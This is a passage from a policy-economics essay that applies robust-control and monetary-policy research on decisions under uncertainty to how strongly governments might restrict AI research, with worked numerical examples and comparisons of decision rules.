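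If a government cares less about later periods, the policy that is optimal in its model can still let the expected squared gap grow without limit. Ku and his co-authors found such cases. In the main example, if each period counts for 10 percent less than the one before, this happens when ρ is between 2.24 and 2.36.

The condition applies to averages, and a typical outcome can be much better. Suppose ρ is 2.5, and each unit of restriction removes either 0.5 or 1.5 from the gap, with equal probability. Under Brainard's rule, the gap is multiplied by 1.5 in a weak period and by −0.5 in a strong one. After one of each, it is three quarters of its original size. The expected squared gap still grows by 25 percent per period, because a few long runs of weak periods produce very large gaps.

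### If the policy effect stays the same

I suspect the assumption that a policy's effect varies independently from one period to the next fits AI worst. If an untried restriction on AI research turns out weak this year, it will probably be weak next year too.

Suppose the effect is permanently either 0.5 or 1.5, and the government can't change its rule. If the effect is 0.5, Brainard's rule multiplies the gap by 0.6ρ each period, so it can keep the gap from growing only if ρ is at most about 1.67. The full response multiplies the size of the gap by 0.5ρ in both cases, so it can do so for ρ up to 2. Brainard's more cautious rule therefore contains less growth than the full response, whereas in the earlier case it contained more.

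When the gap persists, errors no longer cancel over time. If the gap keeps growing when the restriction is weak, that case eventually accounts for almost all of the average loss, even if it is no more likely than the case where the restriction is strong. A government minimising its expected loss over a long future would then want nearly the same response as one preparing for the worst. In practice it would notice that the restriction was weak and tighten it, but the gap would have grown by then.

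The equation also makes overshooting look more dangerous than it probably is. In it, a gap below zero also compounds, so progress that is slightly too slow keeps slowing unless the government steps in. AI research seems unlikely to behave this way. If overshooting does not compound, a forceful response can contain more growth than the table suggests.

### Why costly restriction makes early action more valuable

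The formula for f contains σ² but not σρ². Doubt about persistence makes the future worse but doesn't change the best response. As in Söderström's exception, this is because the government already wants to close as much of the gap as doubt about k allows.

This changes if restriction has a cost of its own, such as delayed medicines. The government then has a reason to close the gap over several periods instead of all at once. Suppose it gives equal weight to the squared gap and the squared restriction, does not discount the future, and has average values of 1 for both ρ and k. The equations that Ku and colleagues use give these restrictions for each unit of the gap:

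| | Policy effect known | Policy effect with a variance of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence known | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Persistence with a variance of 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Uncertainty about the policy's effect lowers the government's response, while uncertainty about the gap's persistence raises it. Any part of the gap the government leaves open might grow, so each unit left open adds more to the expected loss when persistence is uncertain. In this example, equal amounts of the two kinds of uncertainty cancel exactly.

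Long delays add to this if ρ is unknown but constant. Suppose ρ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. An official who uses the average, 1, would expect a gap of 1 to stay at 1. But after ten periods the gap will be either 0.11 or 6.19, an average of 3.15. If a law takes ten periods to come into force, Brainard's rule should therefore start from a forecast gap of 3.15. Using the average ρ instead would make the law about a third as strict as it should be.

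### What persistence would mean for AI

None of these economists studied AI, so applying their results to it requires defining ρ. The gap measures a pace, so ρ depends on what happens to the pace after it rises. If capability leaps once and progress then returns to its old pace, ρ is close to 0. If AI research becomes twice as fast and stays that fast, ρ is 1. If the faster pace gradually fades, ρ is between 0 and 1. If each speed-up leads to another, ρ is above 1.

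A government could lower ρ by preparing for faster progress as well as by slowing it. If better computer defences and more capable regulators raised the pace that society can handle from 1.5 to 2, the gap would shrink without any change in AI research.

The value of ρ depends on the length of the period. A gap that grows by 5 percent a month multiplies by 1.8 in a year, and one that grows by 10 percent a month multiplies by 3.1. Under the main example's limit of 2.24, a government that reviews its rule once a year can contain the first gap but not the second. If it reviews the rule every eight months, it can contain both, provided the effect of each review is no more uncertain than before. Being able to revise a restriction quickly may therefore help as much as making it stricter.

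### The case for compounding

Toner and colleagues describe how a compounding process could unfold. AI first helps with a growing share of research tasks, and each new generation of models takes on more work that used to need people, until AI systems run the whole process. Competition pushes companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the risks. One employee of a leading company told the workshop that he was using AI to generate about a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

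Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But she also stresses that ideas become harder to find, so whether the pace of progress rises depends on which effect is larger.

Her square-root formula for discovery gives a rough test of whether the acceleration compounds. In an invented example, each doubling of the efficiency of AI algorithms also doubles research labour, counting both people and AI. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, the rate of discovery then rises by 41 percent. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 20 percent more discoveries than the last, progress speeds up by 18 percent. If it takes 60 percent more, progress slows by 12 percent. Diminishing returns can therefore stop the acceleration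 from compounding only if they are steep enough.

The result also depends on labour's weight in the formula. If the weight is 0.3 instead of 0.5, doubling labour raises the rate of discovery by only 23 percent, and compounding requires correspondingly weaker diminishing returns. Growth in the supply of chips would help compounding, but a research lab cannot speed up the construction of chip factories just by finding better algorithms.

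### Bottlenecks

The square-root formula may overstate compounding because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. Real research may contain steps that no amount of labour can shorten.

Suppose a quarter of the time spent on a research project goes into steps that AI can't speed up, perhaps waiting for a training run to finish. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.1 times faster. Making everything else a hundred times faster raises the speed-up only to 3.9, and it can never pass 4. Large improvements in AI would then bring smaller and smaller gains in the pace of research.

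Other kinds of bottlenecks are plausible. The workshop report separates research engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from research science, which includes choosing hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding how to divide up computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI still mostly assists people. Companies also have to raise money and buy hardware.

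But if a later model takes over half of the slow quarter, the ceiling on the speedup rises from 4 to 8. The bottleneck argument is strongest against the claim that faster coding alone will produce runaway progress, and weaker if AI keeps taking over the steps that hold research back. Workshop participants with strong views disagreed about whether this would happen.

A constant ρ is probably the wrong description. The gap could compound for a while and then run into scarce chips or hard problems. The size it reaches before then matters to a government. A gap that grows by half in each of four periods reaches about five times its original size before it begins to shrink, so an eventual bottleneck may not be a good reason to wait.

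### Telling compounding from a one-off rise

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with either a one-off rise or the start of a compounding process. Only the future pace can distinguish the two, since it should stay near its new level after a one-off rise but keep rising if the process compounds.

This could take a long time to show up in the data. If the next comparison between two years is as precise as METR's, with a standard error of about 0.16 in logarithms, the pace would have to rise by about 37 percent in a year before a 95 percent interval excluded zero change. Starting from METR's raw figure of 1.9, that means a pace of 2.6. If society can handle a pace of 1.5, the gap would grow from 0.4 to 1.1 before a one-off rise could be ruled out.

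Staff reports of greater help from AI are a poor test of compounding. Cotra argues that this help must keep growing just to hold the pace steady, because the problems get harder. Researchers who now say AI makes them 12 times faster could say 20 times next year without any further acceleration. Evidence of compounding would have to show that the help was growing faster than the problems were getting harder.

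The timing of speed-ups would be more informative. If AI assistance makes progress compound, research should speed up again each time employees start using a better internal model, after allowing for changes in staff and computing power. If the cause was the late adoption of reasoning training, research should speed up once and then continue at a steady pace. OpenAI's single speed-up in 2024 looks more like the second pattern. It would also help to know whether AI has begun to choose the experiments as well as write the code for them.

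Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects until its systems began operating outside the company. A government that waits for public evidence of compounding may therefore see it several periods late. By then, the restriction would have to address the gap that had built up inside the company, which could be much larger than the one officials had measured.

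## What tests in models of the US economy found

The examples so far use invented numbers, but economists have made similar comparisons in models fitted to US data. Many wanted to explain why the Federal Reserve seemed to respond so mildly. The best rules in their models usually moved interest rates much more in response to inflation and output than the Fed actually had. Rudebusch (2001), in *Is The Fed Too Timid?*, tried to reconcile these rules with the Fed's behavior by accounting for uncertainty when calculating the best rule.

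The simplest rules in these tests have the form

interest rate = (inflation coefficient × inflation) + (output coefficient × output)

Inflation is measured from its target, and output is the percentage by which production exceeds what the economy can sustain. In 1993 the economist John Taylor suggested coefficients of 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on output, so a central bank would raise its rate by 1.5 points if inflation were one point above target. The coefficients correspond to f in the compounding model, which is the number of units of restriction applied for each unit of the gap.

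### A two-equation model

*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) used two equations that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had estimated from quarterly postwar data. In the first, inflation depends on its own past and rises by 0.14 points in the next quarter for each percent of excess output. In the second, output depends on its own past and falls by 0.10 percent for each percentage point of the real interest rate. Both effects have a standard error of about 0.03. The persistence of inflation is in effect 1, which means inflation has no tendency to return to target by itself.

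A central bank that trusts this model and wants to avoid inflation, unstable output and abrupt changes in interest rates should use coefficients of 2.71 and 1.58. Onatski and Stock used this rule as their benchmark, then let an imagined opponent distort the model in various ways.

In the broadest version, the opponent can combine shocks and model errors in any pattern, as long as their total size stays within a limit. The rule with the smallest worst-case squared loss has coefficients of 6.42 on inflation and 2.75 on output. With inflation two points above target and output normal, the benchmark bank would raise its rate by 5.4 points and the robust bank by 12.8. If the bank instead aims to limit its largest single miss, the coefficients are 4.80 and 3.33.

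These results made robust control look aggressive, but they show little about errors in the model itself. Onatski and Stock point out that the opponent could produce the same worst cases with shocks alone. When they limited the opponent to errors in the model's coefficients, which could change over time in any way, the robust rule was only somewhat stronger than the benchmark, with coefficients of 3.2 and 2.3. They considered such errors the most appealing description of a central bank's doubts. When only the effects of interest rates on output and of output on inflation could be wrong, the rule's coefficients were 3.0 and 1.73.

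The direction reversed when the errors could not change over time. The output coefficient stayed near its benchmark, while the inflation coefficient fell towards 1, the level below which the model economy becomes unstable.

For most kinds of coefficient error, Onatski and Stock could not compute the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, so they looked for the rule that would keep the economy stable under the largest errors. If all the coefficients can have errors that change over time, no rule of this form guarantees stability once the errors exceed about 0.8 standard errors, which is well within ordinary estimation error. If the errors are constant and affect only the two links between the equations, the limit is 3.3 standard errors. That is roughly the distance between the estimated effect of interest rates, 0.10, and zero, and no rule can guarantee stability if interest rates might have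 no effect.

Onatski and Stock explain that the stronger rules guard against a particularly bad case, in which the economy is unstable on its own and interest rates hardly affect it. A forceful rule helps in that case but makes the economy volatile if the original model is roughly correct. In a simplified version of the model, they also found that uncertainty about how output affects inflation gave no reason to change the rule, because every rule that was optimal without that uncertainty could already withstand errors as large as any rule could.

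### Errors in the data

Early figures for output and inflation are often wrong, so under shrinkage, a rule that responds to the raw figures should have smaller coefficients. This effect may be too small to explain why the Fed responds so mildly. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, report that Rudebusch found that data errors weakened the response only slightly, and that he needed a wide range of uncertainties to come even close to the Fed's actual behaviour.

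Noise in the data made little difference to the broad robust rule either. Onatski and Stock added errors to the inflation and output figures with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1, compared with about 1 for the model's own shocks. The inflation coefficient fell from 6.41 to between 5.84 and 6.23. Even with standard deviations of 2, it stayed above 4.6. They interpret this to mean that noisy data can change the ordinary best rule substantially while barely changing the worst cases that a robust rule guards against.

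### A model in which people look ahead

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used a model in which today's inflation depends partly on the inflation people expect. They estimated its main equations from US data for 1972 to 1996. Their rules also respond to the previous quarter's interest rate, so the rate keeps moving after the first reaction. The coefficients below include these later moves. For the Fed's behaviour from 1980 to 1998, the coefficients are 2.6 on inflation and 0.8 on output.

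A bank that trusts the model and cares mostly about inflation should use coefficients of 16.7 and 6.7. These benchmark coefficients are already so large partly because the bank gives very little weight to keeping interest rates steady. In most such models, the best coefficients become implausibly large if there is no penalty for changing rates.

Broad distrust raised these coefficients further, to 23.1 and 11.3. For a bank that cares mostly about output, the inflation coefficient rose from 6.6 to 8.0, but the output coefficient fell from 10.3 to 7.8.

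Tetlow and von zur Muehlen then assigned the errors to particular parts of the model. Every resulting rule had an inflation coefficient of 3.2 or less, compared with 6.6 in the benchmark. When the bank feared that it had misjudged how past output affects current output over time, the coefficients were 2.0 and 5.4. When it feared a single permanent shift in that relationship, they were 2.0 and 0.8, close to the Fed's actual behaviour. The abstract lists one-time shifts among the fears that strengthen the response, but the paper's results show the opposite. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen did not take the match with the Fed's behaviour as proof that it had reasoned this way.

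The cautious rules guarded against errors in the model, but they performed worse than the benchmark if the model was right. In that case, the average loss was 3.8 for the benchmark, 5.0 for the broad robust rule and 10.8 for the rule closest to the Fed's, on a scale with no natural unit. Several of the cautious rules also left the economy exposed to swings lasting as long as a typical business cycle, the kind central bankers most want to prevent.

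Different aims complicate the comparison between the strong and weak rules. The broad rules minimise the worst-case loss, while the rules for errors in particular coefficients only have to keep the economy stable against the largest possible errors. Some of the weakening may come from this less demanding aim rather than from where the errors lie.

### When broad protection makes things worse

A robust rule is useful only if it protects against the errors the central bank actually makes, and in an estimated model nobody knows what those are. In *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) dealt with this problem by simulating a central bank whose error they knew.

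The mistake comes from Sargent's account of American inflation in the 1970s. The central bank repeatedly estimates from recent data how far unemployment falls when inflation rises. In the true economy, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and people soon expect whatever the bank is doing. The bank does not realise that its own policy is changing the relationship. It pushes inflation up towards 5 percent to reduce unemployment, until it concludes from a run of shocks that the benefit has gone. It then brings inflation down, the benefit seems to return, and the cycle starts again.

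Tetlow and von zur Muehlen simulated 5,000 periods, discarded the first 1,000 and used the same shocks for each type of central bank. A bank that allowed for the imprecision of its estimates, as in Brainard's approach, had an average loss 7% higher than one that treated its estimates as certain. It brought inflation down less often, so inflation stayed high for longer.

Broad robust control did much worse, with a loss of 1.64 in a fairly distrustful version and 2.52 in an extreme one. Permanent inflation of 5 percent would have given a loss of only 1.54. The distrustful bank feared that unemployment would be higher than its model implied, so it tried harder to reduce it through inflation. Under the paper's formula, estimates that would lead the ordinary bank to choose 5 percent inflation would lead the fairly distrustful bank to choose about 9 percent.

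The bank that did best trusted the form of its equation but doubted the two numbers in it, using a method close to one developed by the economist Marc Giannoni. It guarded against the worst values within two standard errors of its estimates. After a period of positive inflation, it feared that more inflation might raise unemployment, so it reversed course. Inflation was volatile but averaged zero. The bank's loss was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a bank that could credibly commit to zero inflation, so the narrow method achieved a bit under half of the possible gain.

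This success depended on how the researchers set up the method. When the bank considered only values within 0.2 standard errors, its loss was 1.10, worse than if it had ignored uncertainty. The researchers also applied the method to the numbers they knew were misleading, but a real bank might not know which numbers to doubt.

### The results together

The table gives each pair of coefficients with inflation first and output second. For the simulated bank it gives average losses instead.

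| Model | What the bank distrusts | Benchmark | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-equation | Shocks and model together, squared loss | 2.71, 1.58 | 6.42, 2.75 | Much stronger |
| Two-equation | Shocks and model together, largest miss | 2.71, 1.58 | 4.80, 3.33 | Much stronger |
| Two-equation | All coefficients, changing errors | 2.71, 1.58 | 3.2, 2.3 | Somewhat stronger |
| Two-equation | Links between the equations, changing errors | 2.71, 1.58 | 3.0, 1.73 | Slightly stronger |
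| Two-equation | Coefficients, constant errors | 2.71, 1.58 | Towards 1, about the same | Weaker on inflation |
| Two-equation, broad robust rule | Data as well (moderate noise) | 6.41, 2.75 | 5.84 to 6.23, 2.59 to 2.76 | Slightly weaker |
| Forward-looking, inflation matters most | Shocks and model together, squared loss | 16.7, 6.7 | 23.1, 11.3 | Stronger |
| Forward-looking, output matters most | Shocks and model together, squared loss | 6.6, 10.3 | 8.0, 7.8 | Mixed |
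| Forward-looking, output matters most | All coefficients, changing errors | 6.6, 10.3 | 3.1, 2.2 | Weaker |
| Forward-looking, output matters most | Delayed effects of past output | 6.6, 10.3 | 2.0, 5.4 | Weaker |
| Forward-looking, output matters most | One-time shift in effects of past output | 6.6, 10.3 | 2.0, 0.8 | Much weaker |
| Simulated bank | Precision of its estimates, average loss | Loss of 1 | Loss of 1.07 | Slightly worse |
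| Simulated bank | Its model in general, worst case | Loss of 1 | Loss of 1.64 | Much worse |
| Simulated bank | Two estimated numbers, wide range | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.90 | Better |

All the robust rules in the two estimated models prepare for a worst case, but some are more than twice as strong as their benchmark and others less than a third as strong. Söderström and Craine found stronger responses while minimising expected loss. As in the simpler models, what a bank distrusts therefore predicts its caution better than whether it minimises expected or worst-case loss. Vague distrust of the whole model mostly strengthens the response, while distrust of particular coefficients or delays often weakens it. Alexei Onatski and the economist Noah Williams similarly found in 2003 that robust rules were very sensitive to how one describes the uncertainty.

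This is a tendency in a few related models rather than a law. Onatski gave Tetlow and von zur Muehlen some of their computer programs, so the studies are not fully independent. When all coefficients may be wrong in changing ways, the robust rules in the two estimated models are almost identical, at 3.2 and 2.3 in one and 3.1 and 2.2 in the other. The rule counts as aggressive in the two-equation model and as attenuated in the forward-looking one only because the benchmarks are so different.

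Doubt about delays can justify a weaker response, as a small example shows. Suppose a gap stays the same if nobody acts, and one unit of restriction removes one unit of the gap. A government that restricts research by one unit for each unit of the gap closes it in a single period. But if the restriction responds to the gap one period late, a gap of 1 becomes 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever because the government is still responding to the old gap after it has closed. If the government responds half as strongly, the swings die out.

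### What the tests can show about AI

No estimated model of AI progress is nearly as well established as these models of the US economy. Governments cannot apply the coefficients to AI, because those depend on how US inflation and output behave. They also lack standard errors for AI like the ones Onatski and Stock used to measure how wrong their model might be.

The stability test is easier to apply to AI policy because it does not require a government to know the size of its errors in advance. It measures how wrong the model could be before a proposed rule fails. Suppose the gap grows by 20 percent per period if nobody acts, and each unit of restriction is meant to remove one unit of the gap. A strict rule applies 0.9 units of restriction for each unit of the gap, and a moderate rule applies 0.4.

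The strict rule still contains the gap if the restriction works only a quarter as well as expected, whereas the moderate rule fails if the restriction works less than half as well as expected. But when the restriction works fully, the moderate rule can tolerate a delay of two periods and the strict rule only one. With the longer delay, the strict rule produces growing swings between too much restriction and too little. Someone who mainly fears evasion therefore has a reason to prefer the strict rule, and someone who mainly fears slow enforcement the moderate one. This assumes that the government keeps reacting to the latest gap. If it knew the delay, it could allow for restrictions already on their way and respond more strongly.

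The simulated bank's experience illustrates a risk of using data that respond to policy. Data on AI progress would do so if companies hid their fastest research to escape a restriction. A government with a vague fear that progress is faster than it looks might then tighten the restriction and drive more research into hiding. A government that specifically doubted the link between the measured and real gaps would have a reason to check the measurements first.

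A central banker whose model calls for raising interest rates by 6.4 points for every point of inflation can compare that result with decades of actual decisions and conclude that something is wrong with the model. An official who gets an equally extreme answer from a model of AI progress has no such record to check it against.

Even a well-established model may not produce stable policy advice. Tetlow (2009) compared 46 successive versions of the main model that the Fed's staff use for forecasting and policy analysis. Important properties changed from version to version, and so did the best simple rules, including rules designed to withstand errors in the model. A government that commissioned a model of AI progress should expect the recommended restriction to change at least as much when the modellers revise the model.

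## Conflicting goals, unequal losses and the choice of worst case

The last of the government's four unknowns is the trade-off between safety and benefits. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, studied a similar problem for a central bank that wants to keep both inflation and output near their targets but is unsure of the parameters that determine the trade-off between them.

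### Paying for safety with lost benefits

Barlevy reduces Giannoni's problem to a loss with two squared terms and one equation linking them. It carries over to AI with a change of labels. Let x be the risk the government expects if it does nothing, b the benefits it gives up by restricting research, and λ the reduction in risk for each unit of benefit given up. The remaining risk is x − λb. If the government weights the two goals equally, its loss is

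b² + (x − λb)²

which is lowest when

b = λx / (1 + λ²)

This leaves a risk of x/(1 + λ²). For x = 1:

| Risk reduction per unit of benefit, λ | Benefits given up | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

Suppose the government's best estimate of λ is 1, but it thinks λ could be as low as 0.5. The low value is the worst case, because the same restriction then adds less safety. Under the worst-case rule, the government plans as if λ were 0.5, so it gives up 0.4 units of benefit instead of 0.5 and tolerates a risk of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Planning for the worst case makes the restriction lighter here because the government fears giving up a lot of benefit for very little safety.

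Averaging the loss over λ points in the same direction. If λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the government minimizes expected loss by giving up 0.44 units.

Economists count Giannoni's result among the aggressive ones, although the central bank in Barlevy's version is more aggressive about only one of its goals. After an inflation shock, it protects output more, and lets inflation drift further from target, than it would if it knew the trade-off. The interest rate may also move more. Giannoni's follow-up, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, found that the robust rule probably responds more strongly to both inflation and output than the rule for a bank that is certain. For AI, the benefits correspond to output, and protecting them means restricting AI less.

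This result has limits. When λ falls from 2 to 1, the benefits given up rise from 0.4 to 0.5, because at 2 the restriction works so well that the government needs less of it. The government may also fear that the danger is greater than estimated. If x could be as high as 1.5 and λ as low as 0.5, a government following the worst-case rule gives up 0.6 units, more than the 0.5 that is best at the original estimates. Anyone who uses the worst case to argue for a lighter restriction should explain why a poor trade-off worries them more than a larger danger.

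The government's loss also depends on whether it commits to giving up a fixed amount of benefit or to reaching a fixed level of risk. Suppose it plans for a λ of 1, but λ turns out to be 0.5. If it committed to giving up 0.5 units of benefit, its loss is 0.81, barely more than the lowest possible loss of 0.80. If it committed to reducing risk to 0.5, it must give up a full unit of benefit, and its loss is 1.25.

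### When too fast is worse than too slow

A government that fears an irreversible disaster would replace the squared gap with a loss that rises faster on one side, such as

exp(a·y) − a·y − 1

When a is positive, this loss grows exponentially with the gap if progress is too fast, but only roughly in proportion to it if progress is too slow. With a = 1, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 4.4, while a gap of −2 gives a loss of 1.1. Small gaps of equal size are almost equally bad in either direction.

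Suppose that k is known and equal to 1, and that the shock u follows a normal distribution with variance σu². The expected loss is then

exp(a(x − r) + a²σu²/2) − a(x − r) − 1

Its derivative with respect to r is zero when the exponent is zero, which gives

r = x + a·σu²/2

Under certainty equivalence, the variance of the shock made no difference to the response. Here it adds to the response directly. With a = 1 and x = 1:

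| Variance of the shock | Best response | Expected loss from the best response | Expected loss from responding with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.00 | 6.39 |

This government trusts its model and minimises its expected loss. It still restricts more when the future is less certain, because it wants a safety margin. On average it keeps AI progress slower than society could handle, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected traffic. Unequal losses alone can therefore support a case for precaution, without robust control or special attention to the worst case.

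Brainard's reason for restraint still applies, but it may not be decisive. If the policy effect is also normally distributed, with a variance of 0.25 as in the main example, and the shock has a variance of 1, the best response falls from 1.5 to 1.32, which is still above both Brainard's 0.80 and the full response of 1.

Unequal losses also change how a government should respond to a noisy measurement, though perhaps by less than one would expect. In the earlier example with METR's index, doubling the standard error lowered the government's estimate of the acceleration factor from 1.6 to 1.4. It also made that estimate less certain, which calls for a larger margin. If the government measures the gap in logarithms, as in that example, the larger margin offsets the lower estimate only when a reaches about 23. At that value, progress 22 percent faster than society can handle would be about 26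 times as harmful as progress too slow by the same factor. A government that sees less difference between the two harms should still restrict less when its data get worse.

Choosing a involves judgements about values as well as facts. Someone who thinks delayed cures would kill more people than fast progress would endanger should choose a negative a, and the same formula then gives less restriction as uncertainty grows.

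### Powell's two exceptions

Central bankers recognise that some errors are worse than others. In his speech *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell (2018) compared policy to medicine and named two cases in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much.

The first is when the bank is trying to avoid a severely adverse event, such as a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates at their effective lower bound, the level near zero below which a central bank can't usefully cut. A bank that may soon reach that bound has a reason to cut more while it still can. AI policy could face a similar limit if a restriction stopped working, for instance once companies in many countries could build the most dangerous systems.

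The second is when people begin to doubt that inflation will return to its target. A weak first response, or even the expectation of one, could increase those doubts and make the problem worse. Similarly, AI companies that saw a weak first rule might speed up because they concluded that the government would never enforce a strict one. Powell was talking only about monetary policy, so both comparisons with AI are inferences.

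At the time, he was defending gradual increases in interest rates rather than calling for forceful action, and he saw no clear sign that inflation was accelerating above 2 percent. He also thought that Greenspan could safely wait in the 1990s partly because the public trusted the Fed to control inflation, which made a small rise in inflation less likely to become a serious problem. A government that invokes either exception needs some evidence that a disaster is close enough to matter, or that a weak initial response would make the gap grow.

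### One table, several answers

The formulas so far need a probability for each outcome, or at least a range of possible effects. With only a few options and a few models, one can compare rules for choosing directly. The losses in this table are invented:

| Restriction | Loss if the gap does not compound | Loss if it compounds | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
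| Light | 1 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Strong | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Minimax picks the strong restriction because its largest possible loss, 7, is the smallest of the three.

The statistician Leonard Savage thought minimax too pessimistic, and in 1951 proposed what economists now call minimax regret. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice given the facts. If the gap compounds, the best choice is the strong restriction, with a loss of 7, so doing nothing has a regret of 13 and the light restriction a regret of 5. If the gap does not compound, the best choice is to do nothing, so the light restriction has a regret of 1 and the strong restriction a regret of 6. A government using minimax regret would choose the light restriction, because its largest regret, 5, is the smallest of the three. Barlevy notes that economists have used this rule to choose treatments for people who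 may respond differently, but not in macroeconomics.

A government that can assign a probability p to compounding should compare expected losses instead. These are 20p for no restriction, 1 + 11p for a light restriction and 6 + p for a strong one. No restriction is best if p is below 1/9, a light one if p is between 1/9 and 1/2, and a strong one if p is above 1/2.

So three reasonable-sounding rules can produce three different policies. If p is 5 percent, minimax still leads to the strong restriction, minimax regret to the light one, and minimizing expected loss to no restriction.

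Minimax also leaves much of the table unused. If the strong restriction's loss without compounding rose from 6 to 11, it would still be the minimax choice, since 11 is less than 12. Under expected loss, the probability of compounding needed to justify it would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

#### What a lack of probabilities implies

People on both sides of the AI debate cite the lack of probabilities. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI is meaningless because there are no past data to check it against. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates. A supporter of minimax starts from the same lack of data and chooses the strong restriction. The lack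 of probabilities cannot decide between these positions on its own, because each side also needs a rule for choosing without them.

Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, especially those that are unprecedented or hard to measure. They point to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded on its tenth launch. Even if each launch had a 7 percent chance of disaster, nine safe launches in a row would happen about half the time.

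They also quote a group of seventeen authors who want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The table's numbers support part of this view. The strong restriction is justified only if the probability of compounding exceeds 1/2, but the light one is justified above 1/9. A government that required a probability above 1/2 for both would do nothing at p = 0.4 and face an expected loss of 8, which the light restriction would have lowered to 5.4.

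#### Adding a model or an option

Now suppose we add a third model, in which restriction backfires and the losses are 4 for no restriction, 8 for a light one and 25 for a strong one. The largest losses across the three models become 20, 12 and 25, respectively, so the minimax choice changes from a strong restriction to a light one, however unlikely the new model is.

Expected loss hardly changes if backfiring is rare. If backfiring has a 1 percent chance, the probability of compounding needed to justify the strong restriction rises from 50 to 51.2 percent. The light restriction also remains the minimax regret choice, and its largest regret is still 5.

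Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the rule does not select can change which of the other options it does. Suppose the two original models include a fourth option, a total ban on AI research, with a loss of 30 if the gap does not compound and 2 if it does. The ban's largest regret is 30, so the rule does not select it. But the ban lowers the best possible loss under compounding from 7 to 2, which raises the light restriction's largest regret from 5 to 10. The strong restriction's largest regret is still 6, so the rule now selects the strong restriction. Someone who wanted that outcome could get it by adding a ban to the list that nobody intended to adopt.

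If a government uses minimax regret, whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence its decision. Under minimax, whoever decides which models count as possible has that influence, and under expected loss, whoever sets the probabilities does.

### The case against planning for the worst

In *Robust Control Made Simple*, Svensson (2000) used a simple monetary example in which the central bank knows only a range for the persistence of inflation and a range for the effect of policy. He found that the worst model always lies at the edge of these ranges, so the recommended policy depends on where their limits are set. He also noted that the models at the edge might be extremely unlikely if one assigned probabilities to them.

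His formula applies to the compounding gap described earlier if ρ and k are constant and there is no penalty on restriction itself. The robust response for each unit of the gap is then the midpoint of ρ's range divided by the midpoint of k's range. If ρ lies between 1 and 1.4 and k between 0.5 and 1.5, the response is 1.2. If a cautious official raises the upper limit for ρ to 1.6, it becomes 1.3, even though there is no new evidence about AI. When the penalty on restriction is large enough, a government following Svensson's rule prepares for the highest persistence and the weakest effect together. If each extreme had a 5 percent chance and the two were independent, the government would be planning for a combination with a 1 in 400 chance.

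Barlevy contrasts this with a puzzle about a hiker who has walked a mile into a dense forest from a straight road and forgotten which way he came. The path that minimizes his longest possible walk gets him to the road within about 6.4 miles. The puzzle specifies the set of possibilities, since the road must lie exactly a mile away in some direction, but economists have to construct the set of models that a policymaker should fear.

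Sims raised a different objection, about rationality, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*. He argued that worst-case planning violates the sure-thing principle, the principle that if you would prefer one action to another whichever way some fact turned out, you should prefer it before you know the fact. Someone who violates this principle can accept a series of deals that together are certain to lose money.

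Ellsberg's second urn gives an extreme example. Suppose a woman holds one ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red and another that pays $100 if it is black. Together they are worth exactly $100. But if she values each ticket separately by its worst case, each is worth nothing to her, and she would sell them one after the other for a dollar each.

Governments could make a similar mistake by assessing measures one at a time. Suppose a disaster with a loss of 10 will come by one of two routes, and nobody knows which. Guarding either route adds a loss of 3 but stops the disaster if it comes that way. Each guard on its own raises the largest possible loss from 10 to 13, so an agency that applies minimax to each proposal separately rejects both. A government that applied minimax to the whole package would adopt both, limiting the loss to 6.

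Sims also criticized the priorities of the robust-control papers he reviewed. They guarded carefully against errors in a model's coefficients but assumed answers to larger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether falling prices could spiral out of the central bank's control. They also assumed that output above its normal level is as bad as output below it. He worried that talk of robustness would distract people from the awkward and controversial uncertainties. A government responding to AI might similarly guard carefully against misjudging a policy's effect while assuming that the losses from going too fast and too slow are equal, even though that assumption could matter more than all the rest.

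#### How defenders reply

Barlevy replies to Svensson that policymakers use minimax when they cannot assign probabilities, so nobody has grounds to tell them that the worst case is unlikely. He adds that a policy designed for the worst case usually also does well in cases close to it, and that there may be no policy that does well in most cases.

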